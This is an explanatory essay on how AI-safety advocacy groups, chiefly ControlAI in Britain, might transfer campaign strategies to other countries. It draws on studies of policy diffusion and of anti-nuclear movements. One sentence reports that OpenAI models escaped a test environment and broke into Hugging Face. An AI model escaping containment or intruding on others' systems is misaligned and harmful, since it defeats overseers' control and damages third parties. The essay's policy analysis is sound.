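# Transferring AI governance advocacy strategies across countries and regulatory sectors

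## What AI safety campaigns do and what transferring a strategy means

AI governance advocacy is the work of people outside government who try to change what rules governments pass on artificial intelligence, which companies those rules bind and how officials enforce them. The groups that do it are young and mostly small. ControlAI, one of the best known, ran its 2025 campaigns with fewer than 15 people. Such groups rarely have time to design a campaign from nothing, so they reuse methods that worked in another country or methods from an older field of regulation, such as arms control.

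Since late 2024, for example, ControlAI's staff have met British lawmakers one by one, explained why they think AI could escape human control, and asked them to sign a public statement. According to *Superintelligent AI*, the group's main campaign page, more than 125 had signed by August 2026, including some members of the devolved legislatures in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. In Paris, CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, is concerned about much the same dangers. Should it start briefing French deputies?

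That depends first on what doing the same would mean, because ControlAI did several things at once in Britain and a French group could copy any one of them without the others.

### What a campaign can transfer

A strategy is a campaign's plan for getting from its activities to a decision by someone with power. ControlAI's British strategy is roughly to explain its argument to legislators, because most have never heard it, then get those it convinces to say so publicly, and use their statements and letters from constituents to push ministers to act. A tactic is one activity within a strategy, such as a briefing, a petition or an advertisement. An ask is the specific thing a campaign requests of a decision-maker. A group also has a message (the reasons and wording it offers a given audience), an organisational form (who runs it and how its branches relate to each other) and sometimes a legal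 text it wants a legislature to adopt.

Transfer means deliberately reusing any of these in another country or sector. The country or sector it came from is the home setting, and the one campaigners take it to is the receiving setting.

When ControlAI took its British campaign to Canada, it kept the format but changed the demand and part of the message. In the British version of its *Campaign Statement*, signatories call on their government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. In the Canadian version, which has a nearly identical design, legislators call on Canada to negotiate an international regime, with verification, that prohibits superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most fields. One likely reason for the change is that Canadians had no similar promise to invoke, since their government's own AI bill had died in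 Parliament in January 2025. ControlAI cites warnings from Nobel laureates and company heads in both texts, but it points British readers to the growth and better public services that specialised AI could bring, and tells Canadians that their protection must be a national security priority.

A German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which was online in April 2026 and may have been only a draft, contained requests that had not been adapted to Germany. A sentence about protecting Germans was followed immediately by one about what Canada should negotiate, and further down was an invitation for members of the House of Lords to add their names.

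Campaigners can also transfer an ask to another country without transferring the legal text. ControlAI drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced at Westminster in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill covers a system if it could seriously damage British security because it can circumvent or disable the human authorities in charge. About two weeks later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American ban. Their definition, as summarised in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or can destroy or disempower humanity. They also added a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department has safety rules in place. ControlAI's founder,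 Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the group had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. But that draft would let other AI development continue, so if the American sponsors borrowed anything from it, they more likely took the ask than the wording.

Campaigners can transfer an organisational form without the rest of a strategy. PauseAI Global, the international body of a volunteer movement, works as a federation of local groups that share a mission, values and a message. Organisers in a new country can open a chapter before they have any plan for their own legislature.

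### The main kinds of group

The groups below want different things, which matters whenever one of them borrows from another.

- ControlAI briefs legislators. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere, and ControlAI counts more than 400 lawmakers briefed in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.
- PauseAI organises volunteers and protests. PauseAI asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding international treaty. Irreplaceable, a newer American group, demands a halt to all frontier AI development, that is, work on the most capable general-purpose models.
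- CeSIA advises governments. In CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, the group describes itself as an independent centre of expertise and think-tank working to prevent major AI risks. It helped launch a 2025 call for international "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that all states would forbid.
- Secure AI Project and Encode help draft bills and get them through US state legislatures. Both worked on California's SB 53, a 2025 law under which frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) must publish their safety protocols and report catastrophic incidents.
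- Public First, which two former members of Congress lead, raises money for American candidates who favour AI safeguards.
- Leading the Future spends on the other side. It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want one national framework in place of differing state laws, and argue that heavy rules would cost the United States its lead.

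The first three pursue a global ask, while the last three mostly fight over American statutes. They can share tactics fairly easily but often can't share asks, because a group that needs a governor's signature this year has little use for a treaty.

### Insider and outsider work

Insider work means advising officials privately, such as by sending a note to a minister's adviser or suggesting an amendment. Outsider work means putting public pressure on officials, such as through a march, an open letter or an advertisement. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety advocacy* describes the difference as one between influencing policy from within established institutions and shifting the political environment around them.

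Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, set for 20 October 2026 with partners such as the Women's March and National Nurses United, was clearly outsider work. Much of the work on SB 53 was insider work. According to 80,000 Hours, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, negotiated definitions and scope with companies, co-sponsoring groups and the governor's office. To keep the bill moving, Wiener's team gave up a requirement for third-party audits, in which an independent body checks a developer's safety practices. ControlAI's briefings fall somewhere between the two, since they are private conversations but the resulting signatures are public.

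Outsider work leaves a record that groups abroad can read and copy. Good insiders leave little record, because officials stop confiding in advisers who publicize the relationship. Groups abroad therefore disproportionately copy the visible strategies, whether or not those contributed most to the original campaign's results.

80,000 Hours warns that even one badly run meeting can limit other groups' access or credibility. A newcomer who copies an insider strategy from another country is probably more likely than most to run a meeting badly. In a small capital, where a handful of officials handle AI, the newcomer may not get a second meeting.

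### How much of the original to keep

In *Learning from Abroad* (2000), the political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh studied governments that adopt each other's policies and distinguished four degrees of transfer. They developed the scheme for public policy, but it also fits campaigns fairly well.

- Copying is direct and complete reuse. ControlAI's German page came close, Canadian sentence included.
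- Emulation takes the idea behind the original and leaves the details. Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign based on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), with frontier AI in the place of warheads.
- Combination mixes parts from several places. A French group that briefed deputies as ControlAI does and built local chapters as PauseAI does would be combining.
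- Inspiration means that an example elsewhere prompts a change, but the result draws nothing from the original's content. Suppose campaigners in Paris heard about the London signatures, concluded that politicians will listen, and went to see ministers' advisers instead (the audience CeSIA itself prefers). They would have taken inspiration and nothing more.

Copying a strategy takes little effort and keeps whatever made the original work, including parts nobody noticed, but it also keeps parts that only made sense in the original setting. Moving down the list lowers the risk of a bad fit, but it also makes the original's success weaker evidence that the new version will work. A group that has only taken inspiration from another campaign is running an untested one and should treat it that way.

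### Why spread is weak evidence

It is tempting to judge a strategy by how many places have taken it up. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), give good reason not to. They followed antismoking laws through the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found support for four mechanisms by which a policy moves from one government to the next. Applied to AI, they would look like this:

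- Learning: a legislator waits to see whether California's incident reports turn up anything useful, and proposes the same duty if they do.
- Competition: a state drops its AI bill because it fears that developers will move next door.
- Imitation: a small state passes California's law because California passed it.
- Coercion: Congress overrides state AI laws and so forces every state to the same position.

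Policies can spread through learning, competition, imitation or coercion, but only learning depends on whether the policy worked. The other three can spread a useless policy just as well as a useful one, although Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the other effects.

A further difficulty with campaigns is that one organisation may carry the same strategy to several countries itself. The spread then reflects its staff and budget, and people in those countries may not have judged the strategy's merits at all. ControlAI wrote of its 2025 work that early results in the United States, Canada and Germany "show that our playbook can be replicated across borders". That seems fair for the tactic, since more than 30 Canadian lawmakers now support the campaign. It is much less clear for the strategy, which aims at a government decision that has not been made even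 in the UK, where ControlAI is based. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, and the government answered that it was not the right approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

Two countries may also be reacting to the same event. The British and American bans appeared within weeks of each other, both after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mondaq links the British bill to that incident and others like it. Sponsors in both countries could have acted on the news without one legislature following the other.

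Some campaign strategies spread while people still disagree about whether they worked. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, presented the nuclear freeze movement as a source of lessons for taming AI. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, recalled columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Anyone who borrows from the freeze has to take a position on whether it worked, and the number of others who have borrowed from it doesn't help settle that.

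A strategy can stop working even in the country where it first succeeded, because the conditions it depended on can change. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht argued that the expert briefings that won over Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, worked in 2023 because politicians knew how little they knew about AI. In this account, the briefings lost their effect once politicians felt informed and the experts had acquired political reputations. ControlAI's later signatures suggest that Leicht's conclusion was too broad, at least for ordinary legislators, many of whom had still never had such a briefing.

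### The setting in late 2026 and the order of the work

Campaigners are borrowing strategies while governments are paying unusual attention to AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham told MPs on 30 November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that Burnham wants G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. In the United States, Democrats take control of Congress in January with several AI bills but no consensus on their core, while President Trump favours voluntary commitments by AI companies. In a September poll that the Associated Press cited, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

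A group considering a transfer does best to ask first whether the strategy worked where it was originally used, and why. CeSIA, for example, would ask what has moved British ministers before asking how many deputies it could meet. Briefings may not be what moved them. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (The Week, 2026) quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who attributed Burnham's new concern to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from officials at the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body.

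Next, the group finds out who makes the decision in the receiving setting and which regulators and standards bodies have a say in it. It then looks at local partners and campaign law, since a ban on foreign money, for example, can rule out a tactic. It rewrites the message and any legal text only after that, because both depend on who will read them. Before trying the adapted version on a small scale, the group decides what result would make it stop.

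## Working out why a campaign succeeded where it began

A campaigner who wants to reuse a strategy can begin by writing out its mechanism, the chain of causes that leads from an activity, through a series of results, to a decision by someone with power. Beside each link, the campaigner then writes its condition, which is what must be true of the place, the people or the moment for that link to hold. For instance, an email to an MP leads to a meeting only if somebody in the office reads messages from strangers and the MP has time to meet.

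Such conditions are easy to miss in the home setting because they always hold there. Researchers who advise governments on anti-poverty programmes often face this problem, and two of their methods suit campaigns well.

### Four questions and a map

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, of the MIT research centre J-PAL, suggested four questions in the Stanford Social Innovation Review:

1. What is the theory behind the programme, broken down into steps?
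2. Do the local conditions hold for that theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence that people in general change their behaviour in the way the theory requires?
4. What is the evidence that someone can carry the programme out well here?

Their own example began in 2013, when Rwanda's president asked J-PAL for lessons from programmes elsewhere in Africa. One candidate was a Kenyan scheme that showed eighth-grade pupils a ten-minute video and some statistics on how much more common HIV was among older men. In a randomised trial, the scheme reduced the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by an older man within a year by more than 60%. The theory was that girls had not known older partners were riskier, and changed their behaviour once they knew.

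J-PAL's team spent two weeks asking Rwandan teenagers what they knew. Most girls already knew that older men were more likely to have HIV, but they overestimated how common it was. While 42% of students thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, the rate among men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7%, compared with 28% in the Kenyan district. Accurate statistics might therefore have made Rwandan girls less careful. J-PAL advised against the programme without going beyond the second question.

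Question three lets a planner use evidence from well outside the original programme. In India, parents got a kilogram of lentils each time they brought a child for vaccination and a set of metal plates when the child completed the schedule. With these incentives, 39% of children completed it, compared with 6% in the control communities. Only one trial had tested that exact scheme, but many studies had found that small costs put people off preventive care. Bates and Glennerster therefore thought the case for trying incentives elsewhere was much stronger than one trial would suggest. Lentils might not be the right incentive in another country, but people there would probably still respond to small incentives.

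Williams (2017), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, developed a similar method called mechanism mapping, which lays the comparison out in three rows. The top row lists the programme's steps, the middle row lists the condition each step needs, and the bottom row lists the actual conditions in the new place. Wherever the bottom two rows differ, the programme is likely to break down or need changing.

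Williams's example is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu that gave mothers extra food and advice on what to eat, and malnutrition among children fell. The World Bank then funded a copy in rural Bangladesh, where mothers learned as intended but malnutrition did not change. A shortened version of Williams's map shows why.

| | Learning | Sharing food | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Mothers learn about nutrition | Mothers use the extra food for themselves and their infants | Nutrition improves |
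| Condition | Mothers can attend the sessions and trust the advice | Mothers control how the household shares its food | More food improves nutrition |
| Rural Bangladesh | Holds | Fails: men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the food | Holds |

Williams admits that choosing which conditions to put on the map is a matter of judgement. The map also predicts only whether a programme will do better or worse than before, not by how much. But one person can draw it at a desk in an afternoon, then break the doubtful steps into smaller ones.

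J-PAL and the World Bank started from programmes that an evaluation had already shown to work. Hardly any campaign has been tested this way, so a campaigner also has to ask whether each link held where the campaign began, and whether the campaign caused it to hold. Williams suggests drawing a separate map for each competing explanation. ControlAI's British campaign would need at least two, one in which briefings moved politicians and one in which outside events did.

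### What ControlAI's British figures show

ControlAI describes its British work as a funnel with five stages: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. The campaign aims for a government decision or a law, which the funnel leaves out, so a map of the campaign needs that as a final stage.

The fullest assessment comes from lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, written with a co-author. About three of ControlAI's staff worked on British legislators. They started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and held more than 160 meetings. By 5 May 2026 they had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster (split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Taking the period as sixteen months, the authors get two rates:

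- 125 signatories ÷ 16 months × 12 = about 94 a year
- 94 a year ÷ 3 staff = about 31 a year per staff member

Both rates depend on what one counts. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, dates the first requests for support to September 2024. Counting from then gives about twenty months, or 75 signatories a year and 25 per staff member. Keeping the sixteen months but leaving out signatories from the devolved legislatures, which can't pass an AI law for the whole country, lowers the figures to about 70 and 23. Dividing by three also ignores the rest of a team of 9 to 15, some of whom worked on publicity and on the tool British subscribers used to send more than 10,000 emails to politicians.

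The conversion rate is the share of legislators who publicly support the campaign after a briefing, excluding those who already supported it. lgonza puts it at about 48.5%. It also excludes anyone who signed without a meeting, and there were probably many of them. Even if all 160 meetings had been first briefings of non-supporters, a 48.5% rate would explain only 78 of the 125 signatories, leaving nearly 50 unaccounted for. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone. Most of the others presumably signed because a colleague had, because they had seen press coverage or because ControlAI asked them by email.

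The rate was also lower at first. By mid-May 2025, one in three of the legislators García Martínez had met had signed (*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, 2025). For the overall rate to reach 48.5%, about six in ten of those she met later must have signed, unless some of the earlier ones signed after mid-May. Her explanation is that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get because they took a risk alone. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange.

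A group starting in a new country has no such supporters to point to, so one in three is a better planning figure than one in two, and may still be optimistic.

The total seems to have grown little after May 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still reported "more than 125" supporters at the end of July. Growth seems to have been fastest in the second half of 2025. If a third of the first 70 signed, there were about two dozen supporters in mid-May 2025. The total passed 100 around December, a gain of about 11 supporters a month, and then took five months to gain another 25. ControlAI may have already recruited the most receptive legislators, or it may have shifted its focus to its bill. Either way, the average of 94 a year reflects a burst of growth, so it is a poor guide to what the next year would bring.

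### The comparison with eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, lgonza and the co-author collected figures for eight other British campaigns. The yearly rates here are each campaign's total divided by its duration.

| Campaign | What supporters did | Total | Rate per year | Staff working on legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on extinction risk and regulation | 125 legislators in 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
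| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers in 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs in 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 MPs in 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130 MPs at its peak, after 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
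| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed open letters | About 50 MPs in 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | 375 legislators in 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Signed an online pledge | 1,152 local councillors in 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Pledged to vote on climate | 223,737 voters in 12 months | Not comparable | Unknown |

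The authors conclude that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most staff-efficient in the set, and recommend giving it more money. They are not neutral, because both belong to the Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all this and ask for criticism.

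Their figures support a somewhat weaker conclusion. ControlAI's total includes peers and devolved legislators, while several of the other campaigns' totals count only MPs. ControlAI signed up around 46 MPs in sixteen months, or about 35 a year. That is well behind the People's Pledge and almost exactly the rate at which Zero Hour, the campaign the authors consider most similar, signed up its 192 MPs. The efficiency claim is also fragile. With one or two people working on it, Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45 supporters per person each year, and ControlAI's 31 falls within that range.

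The comparators were also chosen by hand for variety in method and size, and all are well-known, fairly successful campaigns. ControlAI's high placing is more creditable against such strong competition. But a set without failures can't show which features separate successful campaigns from unsuccessful ones, which is what someone planning a transfer most needs to know. A British group that briefed legislators one at a time without success would have been a more informative comparator than Greenpeace's doorstep pledges.

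The campaigns also differ in how much a signature commits someone to. The 412 MPs who backed the Big Ask signed an early day motion, which is little more than adding a name to a list. Joining the Conservative Environment Network means accepting some broad principles. ControlAI asks for public agreement with a statement about human extinction, which the paper rates as a high commitment, on a par with backing Zero Hour's bill. This seems fair, although the rating is the paper's own judgement and signing either is much easier than voting against one's party.

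During ControlAI's campaign, García Martínez took a YouGov poll into her meetings showing that 79% of Britons wanted an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She could also show legislators a 2023 warning about extinction signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of the main AI companies, and hold the government to its promise of binding regulation. The claim that ControlAI had no advantages at the start therefore needs the most care before a transfer. It is based on a search for advantages such as founders with inside connections, famous early supporters and existing public feeling, which found none. A group in another country may have the warning without the poll or the promise, so it should list all three as conditions.

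### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI began by writing to every British legislator, according to Andrea Miotti's (2026) summary of its results. There are about 1,400 of them, based on lgonza's calculation that 125 signatories are 8.9% of the total. ControlAI has briefed more than 150, so roughly one in nine agreed to meet. García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Writing to everyone worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up, and nobody got angry about the reminders.

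The most likely reason so many legislators agreed to meet is that they needed the help. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. García Martínez judged that 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Many of them found a 45-minute briefing, with room for "silly questions", an easy way to catch up. Where legislators have specialist advisers, or have already heard from several AI groups, the same email might get fewer replies.

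In briefings, García Martínez relies on other people's authority. She says that if she asserts that AI could cause extinction, she has to prove it herself, but if she hands over the 2023 warning and lets the legislator read the list of names, the conversation moves to why those people are worried. She then tries to leave the legislator with arguments simple enough to repeat, because politicians won't want to sign something they can't explain to constituents. Party made surprisingly little difference, less than whether a legislator had a background in computing or a child working in technology.

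Good evidence supports this link. Before the campaign, staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and more than 100 people then did. But there is no comparison group. Legislators who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, and some might have taken up the issue anyway. AI was also in the news throughout the campaign. A House of Lords Library briefing on autonomous AI noted that MI5 had included loss of control among potential future threats in October 2025. García Martínez herself mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside causes.

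News of that sort reached politicians in most rich countries, however, and lgonza and the co-author searched the American, EU and Canadian legislatures and found no earlier group of members who had acknowledged the extinction risk. That suggests a cause particular to Britain, and the campaign is the obvious candidate. But Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has a government institute for testing AI, so its legislators may have been readier to listen than most.

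Bates and Glennerster's fourth question, about carrying out the programme, raises a problem here because the conversion rate is largely the record of one person, García Martínez, and whoever went with her. By February 2026 she had personally given 140 first briefings, usually with one colleague, and 126 of them were to legislators rather than only to their staff. She compares the work to tennis, which nobody learns by reading about it. lgonza concedes that the data can't distinguish a good method from a team that is good at it. The early results of a colleague working alone in Canada suggest that the skill isn't unique to García Martínez, but a group that copies the format with an inexperienced speaker isn't repeating the same test.

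### From a signature to action in Parliament

Publicly signing a statement takes a legislator perhaps a minute. The next step is to write an article, give a quote or speak in a debate, which takes more effort. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came out of the briefings. Even if 20 different people made them, that is fewer than one in six signatories.

Some of the statements went well beyond the text ControlAI had asked people to sign. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, argued in a commentary for the defence think-tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. He wanted governments to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026). Lord Hunt made a similar case for an international moratorium that February in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which mentions ControlAI but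 relies more on warnings from MI5, the AI Security Institute and company heads. It is hard to tell how much a briefing contributed to such an article.

Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer whom Ahmed describes as leading the effort through ControlAI, defined success as serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails suited to that threat. She called for global regulation but did not include a ban in her definition. Some people who sign a campaign's statement will probably not support a particular law once it is proposed.

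The link from supporters to parliamentary action is easier to trace, because Parliament records who did what. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In March Alex Sobel, a signatory, tabled an amendment on emergency shutdown powers with advice from ControlAI, and in September he introduced ControlAI's bill. Stan reported that 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service were among those who signed the letter asking the prime minister to back the bill. Two months later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced another step by a supporter, a Plaid Cymru MP on ControlAI's list.

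ControlAI's role is hard to doubt, since the MP was a signatory and the group had helped with the text. The campaign also depended on parliamentary procedure, which lets British backbenchers table amendments, apply for debates and introduce bills without the government's consent. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a short slot to make the case for a new law. Where party leaders or the government control the agenda more tightly, a hundred signatures might not produce a debate.

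### From Parliament to the government

There is much less evidence for the last step. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government declined to support Sobel's bill and, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI. So far the funnel has produced no law and no concession on either proposal.

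Two of the comparison campaigns made progress, and both had more than signatures to support them. Friends of the Earth had 64% of all MPs signed up to its motion, about 200,000 people writing letters and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign's launch. The People's Pledge worked alongside a rebellion in which 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for a referendum. In both cases ministers had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. ControlAI had the support of about 7% of MPs after sixteen months, spread across parties. That support is useful for starting debates but doesn't threaten a government's majority.

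It also had little access to ministers. Using official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, the count was 314 to none. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind met that department's ministers 37 times, more often than all non-industry groups combined (28).

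According to the paper, this is not a like-for-like comparison. Industry concentrates on ministers, who must disclose such meetings, while ControlAI concentrates on ordinary legislators, who need not. Comparing the 530 industry meetings with ControlAI's meetings with ministers leaves out ControlAI's 160 other meetings and whatever the companies said to MPs, advisers and officials in private. Nor do meetings prove influence, since listening to companies is part of a minister's job. The count does show that ControlAI's strategy relies on legislators to carry its argument to ministers who hear regularly from the companies.

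Andy Burnham's turn towards AI safety in November 2026 is the best test so far of whether the campaign influenced the government. In the campaign's favour, the September letter had asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and on 30 November he promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before Burnham took over in July.

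The G20 was an obvious place for any prime minister to raise the subject of AI. Burnham proposed guardrails on control, openness and independent checking rather than a ban. His own account, from the Prime Minister's Office, credits the AI Security Institute, whose letter he asked to have published, and the heads of AI companies, two of whom he had rung that weekend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports him saying that AI had assisted more cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office.

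Politicians don't always name everyone who influenced them. It is plausible, though nobody has shown it, that months of debates made Burnham quicker to respond to the institute's warning. A campaigner could narrow the question down by asking officials when they began work on the G20 plan and what they were reading at the time. If they started before September, the letter can't have prompted the plan. The case that the campaign had influence would be considerably stronger if they were reading the Lords debates or ControlAI's draft bill.

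Without those answers, a group considering copying the British campaign would fill in its table roughly as follows. The last column gives the group's confidence that each link held in Britain and that ControlAI was a main reason it did.

| Link | Condition | Evidence from Britain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold email to briefing | Legislators have few staff, know little about AI and will meet strangers | More than 160 meetings, starting with no contacts | High |
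| Briefing to signature | Legislators have no fixed position and respect the experts cited; the speaker is skilled | Conversion rate of one in three at first, about 48.5% overall; no comparison group | Fairly high for the effect, low for the exact rate |
| One signature to the next | Legislators trust colleagues who have signed and make introductions | García Martínez's account; nearly 50 signatures from outside the counted briefings | Moderate |
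| Signature to public statement | Supporters can repeat the argument and see a reason to speak | About 20 statements, some of which cite other causes | Moderate |
| Public support to parliamentary action | Backbenchers can start debates and bills without the government | Lords debates, an amendment and a bill, with ControlAI's help on the texts | High |
| Parliamentary action to government decision or law | Ministers need the supporters' votes or fear the issue | No law; the government rejected the bill; Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and company heads | Low |

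## Finding out who decides in the new country

The least certain step in ControlAI's British campaign was the last one, from action in Parliament to a decision by the government. This step also varies most between countries, because it depends on the constitution and the party system. A group can save months of work by studying it before requesting any meetings. Five questions cover most of what the group needs to find out.

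1. Who can start a law? One MP was enough to introduce ControlAI's bill at Westminster. In the German Bundestag, a bill from the floor needs a whole parliamentary group or 5% of the members behind it.
2. Who can block a law? The list should include anyone whose refusal would be enough, such as a second chamber, a president, a coalition partner or a constitutional court.
3. How far can legislators defy their party? Where they nearly always vote as their leaders decide, convincing a party's technology spokesperson may be worth more than convincing fifty backbenchers.
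4. Which matters does another level of government decide? French deputies have little say over the AI models that companies sell in France, because EU law already covers them. A US state can regulate developers but can't sign a treaty.
5. When is the next opening? It may be an election, a summit or a government bill that legislators can amend.

Advocates can answer the first two questions from the constitution and the parliament's rules of procedure. For the others, they usually need help from someone who has worked there. They can check the answers against the country's last two or three decisions on AI by finding out who drafted each one, who had to agree, and who tried and failed to stop it.

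### Four anti-nuclear movements

Political scientists use the term political opportunity structure for the features of a political system that make it easier or harder for outsiders to get what they want. Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, compared the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. These movements at first faced very similar industrial and administrative interests in favour of nuclear power, but in different political systems.

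Kitschelt described those systems along two dimensions. The first is how open a system is to new demands. In Honda's summary (*Political Process Approach*, 1997), a system is more open if it has many parties, a legislature independent of the executive, interest groups that compete freely instead of a few large ones bargaining with the state, and workable ways of building a majority around a new demand. The second dimension is how well the state can carry out its decisions. It can do this better if the administration is centralised, the government has a strong hold on the economy, and the courts are less independent of the government.

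Each combination came with a prediction about how campaigners would behave and what they would gain.

| | Open to new demands | Closed to new demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at carrying out decisions | Sweden: campaigners work through official channels and gain much access and much policy change | France: campaigners turn to confrontation and gain little of either |
| Weak at carrying out decisions | United States: campaigners work through official channels and gain much access but little policy change | West Germany: campaigners turn to confrontation and gain little of either |

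France fitted the scheme well. Its nuclear programme stayed on schedule despite strong opposition near the proposed sites, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, and few French people expected to influence a policy the central administration had already decided. Sweden and West Germany both retreated from a full, long-term commitment to nuclear power. Opponents in the United States and West Germany often went to court, but Kitschelt found no case in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a plant's licence.

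The West German retreat fits poorly with the scheme, which predicted little policy change there. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, suggests an explanation by distinguishing between stopping something and winning a new policy. Stopping something is easier in a weak state, because power is spread among many bodies and a campaign needs only one of them to say no. Winning a new policy is hard everywhere, because a weak state may agree to it but fail to carry it out, while a strong state can carry it out but can also refuse. Kriesi also rated Germany as fairly open, because of its federalism and strong courts.

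Banning superintelligence would require a new law and people to enforce it. Although a ban is meant to prevent something, winning one is therefore politically harder than blocking legislation, as American groups are trying to do by stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws.

Later researchers found faults in Kitschelt's account. Kitschelt counted lawsuits as working through official channels, so they should have been common in Sweden and rare in France. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found roughly the reverse, with considerable litigation in France and much less in Sweden. Hilson, in *Critiquing Kitschelt*, argues that this error invalidates the whole framework. That conclusion seems too strong if one only wants to know where a decision is made, but the error is a good reason not to infer campaigners' tactics from their country's type.

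The sample was also small. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* extended the comparison to 18 countries and concluded that earlier work had overstated the role of institutions by leaving out public opinion and conflict among elites. Both affected the results, as did what the movement was trying to achieve. Kolb expected movements to do better where they only had to prevent a first nuclear programme, as in Denmark or Ireland, than where the state had already spent heavily on one. A more recent comparison, *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, found that neither a critical public nor sizeable protests were enough to change policy.

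### Why the same shock opens some doors and not others

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was close to a natural experiment on the fifth question. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests before and after the accident in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. In the first weeks nobody could tell which of these countries the fallout would hit hardest, yet the number of protests rose sharply only in West Germany.

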